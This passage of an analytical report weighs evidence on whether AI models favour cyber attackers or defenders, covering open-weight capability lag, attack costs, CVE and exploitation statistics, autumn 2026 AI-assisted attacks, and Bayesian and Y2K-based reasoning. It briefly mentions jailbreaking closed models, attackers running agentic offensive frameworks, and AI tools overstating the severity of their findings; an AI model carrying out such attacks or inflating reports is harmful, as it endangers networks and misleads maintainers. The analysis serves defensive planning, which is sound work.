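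Faghani's model follows compromises as they spread through a company. The simulated company has 260 connected systems, and each unfixed flaw makes a system easier to break into, both directly and from a neighbour. Faghani made up the inputs, so the results show how the mechanism behaves and do not measure any real company. With discovery running eight times faster than normal, the risk scores, which weight compromised systems by their importance, were:

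| Response | Unfixed flaws per system | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Double the capacity to fix flaws | 0.330 | 0.657 |
| Cut the strength of connections between systems by 60% | 0.883 | 0.828 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 |

Faster fixing did better than separating systems on every measure that Faghani reports, although Faghani's summary states that separating systems can reduce the spread of a compromise more. Doing both gave the lowest risk, by a small margin.

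*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) extends the first model by adding attackers who attract other attackers, as happens when word of a usable flaw spreads. Defenders' discovery rate and spare patching capacity must both exceed the rate at which the number of attackers grows. In the starting case, that growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20. Attackers still exploit each flaw 34 times on average before it is patched.

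Doubling AI on both sides raises spare patching capacity to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but the crowd now grows at 0.55. Because the crowd grows faster than the discovery rate, the average number of exploits has no upper limit. A small number of flaws that defenders take very long to find would attract enough attacks to cause this, even though most flaws would still attract few.

This result depends on Cosandal and colleagues doubling the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which each one finishes and leaves. The crowd's growth rate therefore almost quadruples. If AI doubled the finishing rate as well, the same formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. The example shows that equal improvements can change the balance between attackers and defenders, but not in which direction. It more reliably supports putting extra effort wherever defenders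 are slowest, which may be patching one year and discovery the next.

### How long defenders keep a head start

In these models, defenders fare worst when only attackers have AI. Restricted release aims for the reverse by giving defenders access before attackers. The usual way to estimate this lag is to compare closed models with open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

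In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes one comparison behind this estimate, in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, a model 4.3 months older, on 70 narrow tests. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap on Epoch AI's index, with GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

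Open models have been weakest at developing exploits. That month, the British institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the program in any of 41 exploit-development tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. It did complete a 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

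By December the next version had caught up with the closed models of early summer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot published the Kimi weights five months later, in November. Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's offensive skills before publishing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). These tests covered attacks on networks, so open models may still be further behind at developing exploits.

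Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview in April, about seven months before a model at least as good at attacking networks was free to download. That was enough time for a browser maker to fix hundreds of flaws, but not for most of the maintainers who received Anthropic's reports. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027.

The real access lag could be shorter, because a criminal might steal a customer's account or jailbreak a closed model, and a government might have a strong model of its own. It could be longer for small-time attackers, because a model with trillions of parameters needs far more hardware than a home computer has. Defenders outside a restricted programme get no head start.

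### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full simulated attack with Mythos Preview costs $5,000 to $10,000, assuming about 100 million tokens at July's prices. With cheap models such as Grok or DeepSeek, the same attack could cost as little as $50 to $100. A budget of $1 million would pay for 100 to 200 attempts with Mythos Preview, or at least 10,000 with a cheap model.

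These are prices per attempt, so the cost of a success also depends on how often attempts succeed. Mythos Preview finished AISI's easier network in three of ten attempts, so each success cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000. A model that costs $100 per attempt would cost less per success if it succeeded more than about once in 170 attempts. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports AISI's figure of about $42 per successful run for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The networks differ, so the two figures do not give an exact rate of decline, but computing costs no longer keep many attackers out. The estimates exclude a criminal's other expenses, such as hiding the attack and collecting the money.

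Low prices weaken one of the main arguments for an attacker advantage. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, warned that the best AI might become so expensive to run that defenders could not afford to use it on all their systems, while an attacker could still afford to use it on one. At $42 a run, a company could test thousands of systems. But it would still have to fix the vulnerabilities it found, and many more people could afford to attack it.

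### What the experts concluded

The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because it shortens the main stages of an attack and lowers the skill required. They think it could give defenders a fundamentally stronger position over the longer term if investment and coordination continue. They also think limits on access to models can give defenders more time but are unlikely to last. Their forecast resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, and investment is essential to it because the advantage won't shift to defenders without enough repairs.

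CNAS wrote in September 2025, before Mythos Preview, that AI had so far helped defenders on balance. It gave three reasons why this might change: the cost of running the best models, the automation of whole attacks, and reliability problems that hurt careful users more than reckless ones. AI has since automated whole attacks, at least in tests, and falling prices have made cost less of a factor. CNAS concluded that the net advantage is "not predetermined" and depends partly on decisions about research and deployment.

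Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that the balance favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then asked how AI would affect each. Lohn found the subject too varied for a single answer. Part of the difficulty is that people use "balance" to mean different things, including spending, damage, the power to threaten a rival and inconvenience. AI could make attacks more frequent but less damaging, in which case the answer would depend on which of these a person cared about.

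These judgments are compatible. The National Academies describe a likely path for society as a whole, and Lohn objects that few organisations are average. The attacker-advantage claim is most convincing for organisations that patch slowly, run old systems or depend on overworked maintainers, and least convincing for companies that control their own code and can update every copy. None of the three gives a date for when defenders would gain the advantage, so a planner has to assume how long the dangerous period will last and check whether the plan would still work if it lasted longer.

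## What records of real attacks show

Simulated networks and queueing models give only indirect evidence of how AI might affect real organisations. The main records of what has happened are the public CVE catalogue and several catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws with published evidence of an attack. In the first half of 2026, the number of CVEs grew much faster than the number of KEVs. That autumn, government agencies began to report a sharp rise in attacks, much of which neither kind of catalogue would record.

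### Over 100,000 new entries

VulnCheck's count of CVEs published in 2026 reached 100,222 on 13 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, compares it with another public tally, CVE.ICU, which had 97,664 the next morning and 48,150 for all of 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and mentions a September projection of 96,000 CVEs by the end of the year. Both tallies passed 96,000 about seven weeks before the year ended.

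Critical flaws also became more common. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven a day in 2018–21, 10 a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Their data end on 18 May, so the last figure covers only seven weeks.

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in CVEs to researchers who search with AI. This is an expert's estimate, because CVE records have no standard field for how someone found the flaw. The makers of Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, give another reason, which is that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. Aldasoro and colleagues add that the software industry and the number of security researchers have grown.

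### Whether exploitation doubled as well

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of CVEs. If that share applied to both years, the number of exploited flaws would have doubled along with disclosures, from about 670 in 2025 (1.4% of 48,150) to about 1,400 so far in 2026 (1.4% of 100,222).

But the share was higher in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts 884 newly exploited flaws that year, or 1.8% of the CVEs. The share fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), to 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was 1.4%, as KEVs rose by 10% on the previous six months and CVEs by 45%.

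The share also doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a new flaw, because VulnCheck divides the flaws added to its KEV catalogue in a period by the CVEs published in that period, and many of the exploited flaws are years old. Only 47.7% of the 884 flaws had 2025 CVE numbers (VulnCheck, 2026). That is about 420 flaws, so attackers used roughly 0.9% of 2025's CVEs before the year ended.

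Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) separately counts 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports growth of "almost 100%", but the monthly averages it gives, 10.5 and 18, show an increase of about 70%.

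The 2026 counts stop at different dates, so the table compares average daily rates with those of 2025:

| What is counted | 2025 | 2026 | Daily rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CVEs (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | 2.3 times |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck, mid-year) | 884 | 495 by 30 June | 1.1 times |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck, autumn) | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November | 1.8 times |
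| Exploited flaws (Google) | 127 | 141 by 31 August | 1.7 times |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk | 28 | 75 by 31 August | 4 times |

Exploitation has therefore risen, but probably by less than disclosure. Google's figures give the best comparison of the two years because one team counted both in the same way. They may slightly understate the growth in exploitation, because Google appears to count only flaws that were disclosed and exploited in the same period, and the 2026 period is four months shorter.

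VulnCheck's autumn figure is harder to interpret. If its catalogue gained 495 flaws by the end of June, it gained another 868 in the next four and a half months, at more than twice the earlier daily rate. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues including VulnCheck's, had only 674 new entries by the end of August. If the records are comparable, about half of the year's entries arrived in the following ten weeks.

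That jump could mean attacks surged in the autumn, or that cataloguers were catching up on old ones. Jericho (2026), in *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About*, describes such a catch-up at VulnDB, a commercial database. Its count of exploited flaws rose from 4,123 at the start of 2025 to 7,014 in April 2026, largely because of a deliberate effort to record past attacks. Until VulnCheck explains the jump, a planner should treat the figure of 1.8 times as possible but not established.

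Some of the rise may also continue an older trend. Rapid7 (2026), which sells security products, found that the number of newly disclosed flaws scoring seven or more that attackers exploited had already doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146.

### Which flaws AI finds

Google's researchers also compared the flaws that AI had probably discovered with all the others. Half of the AI-discovered flaws allowed remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run programs on someone else's machine. Among the others, 26% did. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives Google's own risk ratings, which differ from CVSS scores:

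| Google's rating | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Higher (the remainder) | 3% | 3% |

The flaws AI found were more serious on average because more of them were medium-risk. The share rated above medium was the same in both groups. The researchers think the difference largely reflects how people use AI agents, since research programmes tend to aim them at infrastructure and sensitive boundaries between users. The figures therefore don't show that AI is naturally better at finding serious flaws. They also leave out many AI discoveries, because cloud providers often repair their own services without requesting a CVE.

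Attackers can react quickly to a flaw discovered by AI. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let a stranger run commands without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven.

VulnCheck's findings were less alarming. It found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, and considered this close to the overall share of 1.4%. But the overall share includes attacks on old flaws, while the flaws credited to AI are probably mostly recent. A fairer comparison might be the 0.9% of 2025's CVEs that attackers used that year. By that measure, attackers seem slightly more likely to use flaws credited to AI, but 14 cases are too few to be sure, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

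### How fast attacks follow disclosure

Published figures for the time to exploitation range from months to negative values. VulnCheck reports a median of 80 days from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of an attack, down from 120 days in 2025. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a mean of minus seven days from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which implies that attacks began, on average, a week before a patch existed. According to Cornelißen, CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks for which demonstration code was public began within 48 hours of the code's release.

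These figures are compatible because they count time from different events. VulnCheck counts from when a CVE appears, Mandiant from when a patch does, and CrowdStrike from when someone publishes demonstration code, which may be much later. All three also leave out the great majority of flaws, which attackers never use.

Means and medians can also differ widely. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 120 days before its patch, another on the day of its patch, and three more 5, 10 and 70 days after theirs. The mean time from patch to exploitation is minus seven days, but the median is five days. The mean is negative only because of the one long-running secret attack.

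The dispute sharpened in April, when a Cloud Security Alliance paper on Mythos stated that the time to exploitation had fallen to "minutes". Jericho, who has long worked on vulnerability databases, traces the claim to the site Zero Day Clock and argues that a serious error in the site's method undermines it. The site's makers now point out that their KEV counts use the date a catalogue first listed a flaw, which can be long after the first attack. Listing delays therefore make attackers look slower than they are, so attacks appear to speed up when a catalogue shortens those delays.

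VulnCheck's detailed figures are more informative than any single average. They group exploited flaws by the time between publication and the first evidence of an attack:

| Time after publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (attack came first or on the same day) | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
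| Over 2 years | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |

In six months of 2026, attackers exploited almost as many flaws 1–31 days after publication as in all of 2025. Attacks on or before the day of publication became slightly less frequent. Google found a similar pattern. In its data, exploited zero-days rose from about eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, while exploited N-days rose from roughly three a month to seven. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patched and unpatched versions of a program than to look for new flaws, a danger Carlini and colleagues described in April.

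The median can also fall when attackers are no faster. Suppose attackers use 10 of each year's new flaws within a month and another 15 two years later. In a normal year, the median delay is two years. If the number of new flaws doubles, attackers use 20 new ones that year but still only 15 old ones, and the median drops below a month. CVEs rose by 45% in half a year, so this effect may explain some of the fall from 120 days to 80. It can't explain the whole table, because a larger supply of new flaws should also have produced more attacks on or before the day of publication.

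Meanwhile, the median time owners take to install a patch has risen from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, cited by Tenable (2026), another security company. In VulnCheck's figures for 2026, 39% of exploited flaws had come under attack by day 31, before a typical organisation would have finished patching.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 3 November the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Its experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

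According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, organisations in several sectors reported attacks by people using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Security testers had built these tools to probe their clients' defences, and attackers combined them with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses exploited were new. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency's view that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

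Google and Mandiant found a similar tool in use. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that one framework exploited flaws without any human input, and that patches for those flaws already existed. Installing the patches would have protected an organisation from those exploits.

Japan's figures suggest a larger surge. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is almost eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. There may have been fewer attacks than reports, however, because one break-in at a shared supplier could oblige many of its customers to report.

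On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Agencies in three countries have described a rise that began at about the same time. Only Japan's regulator gave a number, which covers breaches of every kind, so how much AI contributed is unknown.

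### Attacks that the catalogues miss

A KEV catalogue lists each flaw once, whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000. It wouldn't grow if an AI framework attacked thousands of machines in the autumn through flaws already on the list. The attacks that the NCSC described used known weaknesses, so they could have multiplied while the number of exploited flaws barely changed. VulnCheck's modest figures for the first half of the year would be weak evidence against such a rise in attacks even if they covered the same months.

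Catalogues of exploited flaws also grow when people look harder, so software that is watched less closely will look safer than it is. In April, by Jericho's count, CISA's catalogue had 1,559 flaws, the European Union's had 1,572 and VulnCheck's had 4,757. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the newly exploited flaws. Only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that flaws in content management systems, which run websites, made up 163 of VulnCheck's 495 new entries. Attackers target these systems heavily, but firms that protect WordPress sites also report many of the attacks. One such firm, Patchstack, was the first to report 70 of the 495.

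VulnCheck thinks it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up with the growth in CVEs, because evidence of attacks often surfaces late. A flaw published in October 2026 could still be added to the catalogue in 2028.

Identifying AI's part in an attack is harder still. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that attackers do not report their own methods, so breach records usually show the kind of incident but not the tools used. An investigator may recognise a known framework or notice commands arriving faster than a person could type. But a criminal who used a model to write an exploit and then launched it by hand might leave no sign of the model.

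Most intrusions don't begin with a software flaw. In Verizon's study, exploiting such flaws was the most common way in, but it accounted for only 31% of breaches. Others began with, for example, a stolen password or a deceptive email. AI can help attackers with those methods too, and a count of vulnerabilities wouldn't reflect that.

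## How far each piece of evidence should move a planner

Both sides of the dispute can cite audits, test scores and attack reports that fit their view. How much an observation should change a planner's probability for a claim depends on how surprising the observation would be if the claim were false.

### A nearly clean audit

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if one claim is true than if its rival is. To use it, multiply the old odds by the ratio:

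**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

In May, Stenberg reported that Mythos Preview had found a single vulnerability in curl. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a result has a probability of 0.8 if the danger is overstated and 0.5 if it isn't. The second number is high because curl is so heavily audited that even a very strong model might find little. A planner should then multiply the prior odds that the danger is overstated by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6. This raises a prior probability of 50% to 62%, and one of 20% to 29%.

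A long list of serious flaws would have changed the planner's estimate more, because success on a very hard target is more surprising than failure. If that result had a probability of 0.2 under the overstatement claim and 0.5 otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 0.4, and a planner who had given the claim a 50% chance would lower it to 29%.

The ratio also depends on the exact claim. After the May scan, a community effort found 18 more vulnerabilities in curl, four of medium and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026), so the code was evidently not clean. This makes the May result stronger evidence that Anthropic exaggerated its model's skill, because a weaker model is more likely to miss 18 flaws. But the discovery counts against the claim that AI in general adds little, because AISLE's AI system found the oldest of the 18.

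### Looking for evidence that separates the claims

The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed a method for intelligence analysts to sort this kind of evidence. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes how people usually pick the explanation they find most likely and then look for evidence that fits it. They tend to find plenty, but most of it fits the other explanations too.

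In Heuer's method, the analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses and all the important observations, including things that should have happened but didn't. For each observation, the analyst asks how probable it would be under each hypothesis. The analyst sets aside observations that are about equally probable under all of them, just as a doctor can't use a high temperature alone to tell which illness a patient has, and uses the rest to try to disprove hypotheses. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, reports how likely every hypothesis is, and says in advance what would change the conclusion.

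Heuer's method compares competing hypotheses, but the overstatement, step-change and attacker-advantage claims about AI can all be partly true, so the table below compares each claim with its own denial. "Weak" means a likelihood ratio of less than 2 in the direction shown, "moderate" means 2 to 5, and "strong" means more than 5. The entries are illustrative judgments, and a dash means that the observation barely helps distinguish a claim from its denial.

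| Observation | Danger is overstated | Capability jumped | Attackers gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic called its model too dangerous to release | – | – | – |
| Mythos Preview found one flaw in curl | Weak, for | – | – |
| Maintainers upheld at most 56% of Claude's serious ratings | Strong, for | – | – |
| Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend | Moderate, against | Strong, for | – |
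| GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in all 12 runs | Strong, against | Moderate, for | – |
| New CVEs more than doubled | Weak, against | – | – |
| Maintainers had fixed 12.4% of the flaws reported to them | – | – | Moderate, for |
| Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox | Moderate, against | Weak, for | Moderate, against |
| Agencies reported more AI-assisted attacks in the autumn | Moderate, against | – | Weak, for |

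Anthropic's announcement should not change a planner's estimate of the severity, because the company had reasons to make it whether or not the model was dangerous. The doubling of CVEs should change the estimate only slightly, because it has several possible causes besides better models.

The first column contains strong evidence both for and against the overstatement claim. In such cases, Heuer advises reconsidering the wording of the hypotheses. Here the claim should be split in two, because a planner who keeps it whole will find the evidence balanced and learn nothing from it. The maintainers' ratings support the claim that AI tools exaggerate how serious their findings are, while the Zero Energy result contradicts the claim that people exaggerate what AI can do.

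The step-change column relies heavily on Epoch AI's estimate. If Mythos Preview's true lead was only three months, the low end of the estimate, that entry would fall from strong to weak.

The fix rate and the Firefox result in the last column come from different kinds of organisation, so an average of the two would describe neither. A planner should give more weight to the result from the kind of organisation more like their own.

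### Whether the method improves judgment

Researchers have tested Heuer's method on working analysts, with disappointing results. In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts used 12 clues to judge which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to. Half had just been trained in the method and had to use it. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% for the trained group and 154% for the others. The trained group's average error was 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither favours the method.

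The trained analysts were much better at judging which clues were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the clues' actual value, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. However, this did not make their final answers more accurate.

Part of the problem may be how the method adds up the evidence. In its usual form, analysts choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it and don't count evidence in favour. Suppose there are five independent observations. Four are each three times as probable under hypothesis A as under B, and the fifth is nine times as probable under B as under A. An analyst might mark the first four as neutral for B and the fifth as contradicting A, and so choose B. But multiplying the ratios gives 81 ÷ 9, which favours A by nine to one. Heuer did allow analysts to put probabilities in the table, and warned them not to let it determine their conclusion.

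The bias the method is meant to correct may also be less common than Heuer thought. In a study of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, about two-thirds already weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025) criticises Heuer's approach for blaming failures on psychological bias while neglecting logical errors.

Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts more. Rescaling each person's probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%. Averaging all 50 rescaled answers brought the total reduction to 61%, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. A planning team could use the table to decide which evidence matters, then have three people estimate the probabilities separately and average their estimates.

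### One experiment reported many times

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the observations are independent. In April, Newport listed several findings that seemed to undercut Anthropic. Two of them were Fort's experiment with eight models and a report from the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, that small models had recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis. A reader pointed out in the comments that the chief executive had been quoting Fort's experiment, so the two findings were not independent.

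Other well-known commentators also cited the experiment. If it has an illustrative likelihood ratio of 1.6, it raises a 50% probability to 62%. A planner who counted five reports of it as five separate experiments would apply that ratio five times and reach 91%.

The same mistake can exaggerate the danger. The NCSC's announcement of a "major step change" was a response to AISI's Zero Energy results, so it adds the agency's expert opinion but no second test.

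Some evidence is only partly independent. AISLE and Semgrep ran separate experiments and reached different conclusions, but both used the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. If those flaws are unusual, both results could be misleading. When evidence overlaps like this, the combined ratio should be smaller than the product of the separate ratios.

### What a seller's word is worth

Newport concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone can verify them independently. That is reasonable for an announcement without supporting evidence. If a company would call its model dangerous with probability 0.9 when it is and 0.6 when it isn't, the announcement should multiply a planner's odds that the model is dangerous by only 1.5. The announcement would be evidence that the model is safe only if the company were less likely to call a model dangerous when it is than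 when it isn't.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes Isaac Evans, the chief executive of Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools. Evans called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought that policymakers had reacted more strongly than the evidence justified. Semgrep could profit from a scare, so Evans is less likely to have invented his criticism of policymakers than his praise of Mythos.

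A claim also deserves more weight if other people could have exposed it as false. When Mozilla announces that it fixed 271 flaws, its own developers and outside researchers can examine the changes, whereas nobody can check an unnamed company's story about a narrowly avoided attack.

### The year-2000 problem

A successful precaution can make a real danger look imaginary, because the damage never happens. People on both sides of arguments about expert warnings cite the year-2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion finding and fixing the affected systems, and there were few serious failures when the new year began.

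*The Y2K scare*, by the economist Quiggin (2005), argues that most of this money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems, yet it had little trouble. Many small businesses and schools that had not prepared also had little trouble. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical system failing in 1999, Quiggin thought the best forecast for 2000 was also zero.

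Martyn Thomas disagrees in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). He led the international Y2K work of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he had a stake in that work's reputation. He lists faults that testers found in time, including one that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. Some faults got through. A computer system used in nine hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome test results. Thomas also says that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell their services, which deserves some weight because it counts against his own side.

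Thomas and Quiggin disagree most about why unprepared countries escaped. Thomas says that early starters got suppliers to correct their products and paid for tools that made repairs far cheaper, which rescued those who started late. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* makes the same argument about software patches. Quiggin replies that this contradicts the warnings at the time that every organisation had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and that if waiting for other people's repairs worked for Italy, Australia could have waited too.

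Some invented probabilities show why this matters so much:

| Observation | If the danger was real | If it was imaginary | Ratio in favour of "imaginary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few failures where people prepared | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Few failures where they didn't, if others' repairs did not help them | 0.30 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| Few failures where they didn't, if others' repairs did help them | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.6 |

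A quiet year in well-prepared countries provides almost no evidence. Unprepared countries provide more, but how much more depends on whether repairs made elsewhere protected them.

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gathered evidence about the danger of the millennium bug before 1 January 2000. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at about 5%, of lesser but significant disruption at 15%, of indirect disruption from business failures abroad at 60%, and of no measurable economic damage at 20%. The university then surveyed the systems in its departments and colleges. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) reports that none of the faults found would have seriously affected the university's operations even if everyone had ignored them until January. Anderson lowered his estimate of the danger in print three weeks before the new year. He considered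 what each fault would have done if left alone, so he avoided the argument about whether the repairs or the lack of danger explained the outcome.

Few others did this. *Y2K*, the economist Quiggin's look back after 25 years, observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that almost no serious research has compared the costs and benefits of the possible responses. Australia's Senate produced a five-page report on 12 billion Australian dollars of spending.

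If 2027 is quiet, people will have the same argument about AI-driven discovery. A maintainer who fixes a flaw can record whether an attacker could have reached it and what it would have let them do. Comparing organisations that patched quickly with similar ones that patched slowly would also help, provided the slow ones were not just less attractive targets.

The comparison with Y2K has limits, however, because attackers look for machines that nobody has repaired. Quiggin's preferred policy of fixing most systems when they fail works when failures are visible and reversible, but a company cannot take back a stolen customer database. In 1999, other people's repairs could protect an organisation that had done little, whereas a published security patch may endanger such an organisation by showing attackers how to break into machines that haven't installed it.

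### A quiet period with restricted access

On 20 May, about six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Insurance Journal reported that early fears of Mythos were "looking overstated". Only selected organisations could use the model at the time, and it needed a lot of computing power and skilled setup. Few criminals could have used it, so the lack of a disaster was weak evidence about what would happen if more of them could.

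The absence of a catastrophe while access is restricted is only weak evidence that models like Mythos Preview are safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of those months passing without one is 90% if the models will cause a catastrophe once widely available, and 99% if they pose no such danger. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, which raises a 50% probability that the models are safe to 52%. A year without a catastrophe when anyone could run such a model would be stronger evidence. If the chance of such a year were 40% in the dangerous case and 98% in the safe one, the ratio would be about 2.5, enough to raise the same 50% to 71%. That year has barely begun, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only in November.

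Heuer recommends that anyone tempted to write that there is no evidence of something first ask whether they could realistically expect to see the evidence if it were true. In 1998, US intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, shortly before India tested one. Analysts had not properly considered that India might be hiding its preparations. Intelligence services that use AI to break into networks would also hide it.

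The opposite mistake is to expect widespread attacks. SecurityWeek notes that more than 30 billion devices use curl, yet nobody has publicly reported a successful real-world attack through any flaw in it. Another year without one would be very weak evidence for or against any of the three claims.

The quiet was also only partial. According to the same Insurance Journal article, Google announced on 11 May that a major cybercrime group had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale. Google called it the first such case.

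### Earlier alarms about security tools

A planner can also set a starting probability by looking at how similar alarms turned out. In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned computers on a network for well-known weaknesses. Critics feared it would let unskilled people break into machines all over the internet. Defenders had some warning, and programs that detected SATAN scans soon appeared. The wave of break-ins did not follow, and network scanning became a routine part of security work.

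Repairs cannot fully explain why no disaster followed SATAN's release. In late 1996 Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent sites, including those of banks and newspapers, and found serious weaknesses in more than 60%. Many organisations had stayed exposed without suffering a disaster, which supports Grossman's view that criminals are not limited by a shortage of weak targets. But far less money and infrastructure depended on the internet in 1996 than now. SATAN also identified only known weaknesses, and its users still had to know how to exploit them.

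Fuzzing is a closer comparison because it finds new flaws. In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin showed that random input could crash a quarter or more of the standard Unix programs they tested. Powerful free fuzzers spread in the 2010s, and attackers could run them as easily as defenders. Google began fuzzing important open-source projects continuously in 2016, and by 2025 its service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities. Defenders seem to have gained a great deal, although attackers kept finding zero-days.

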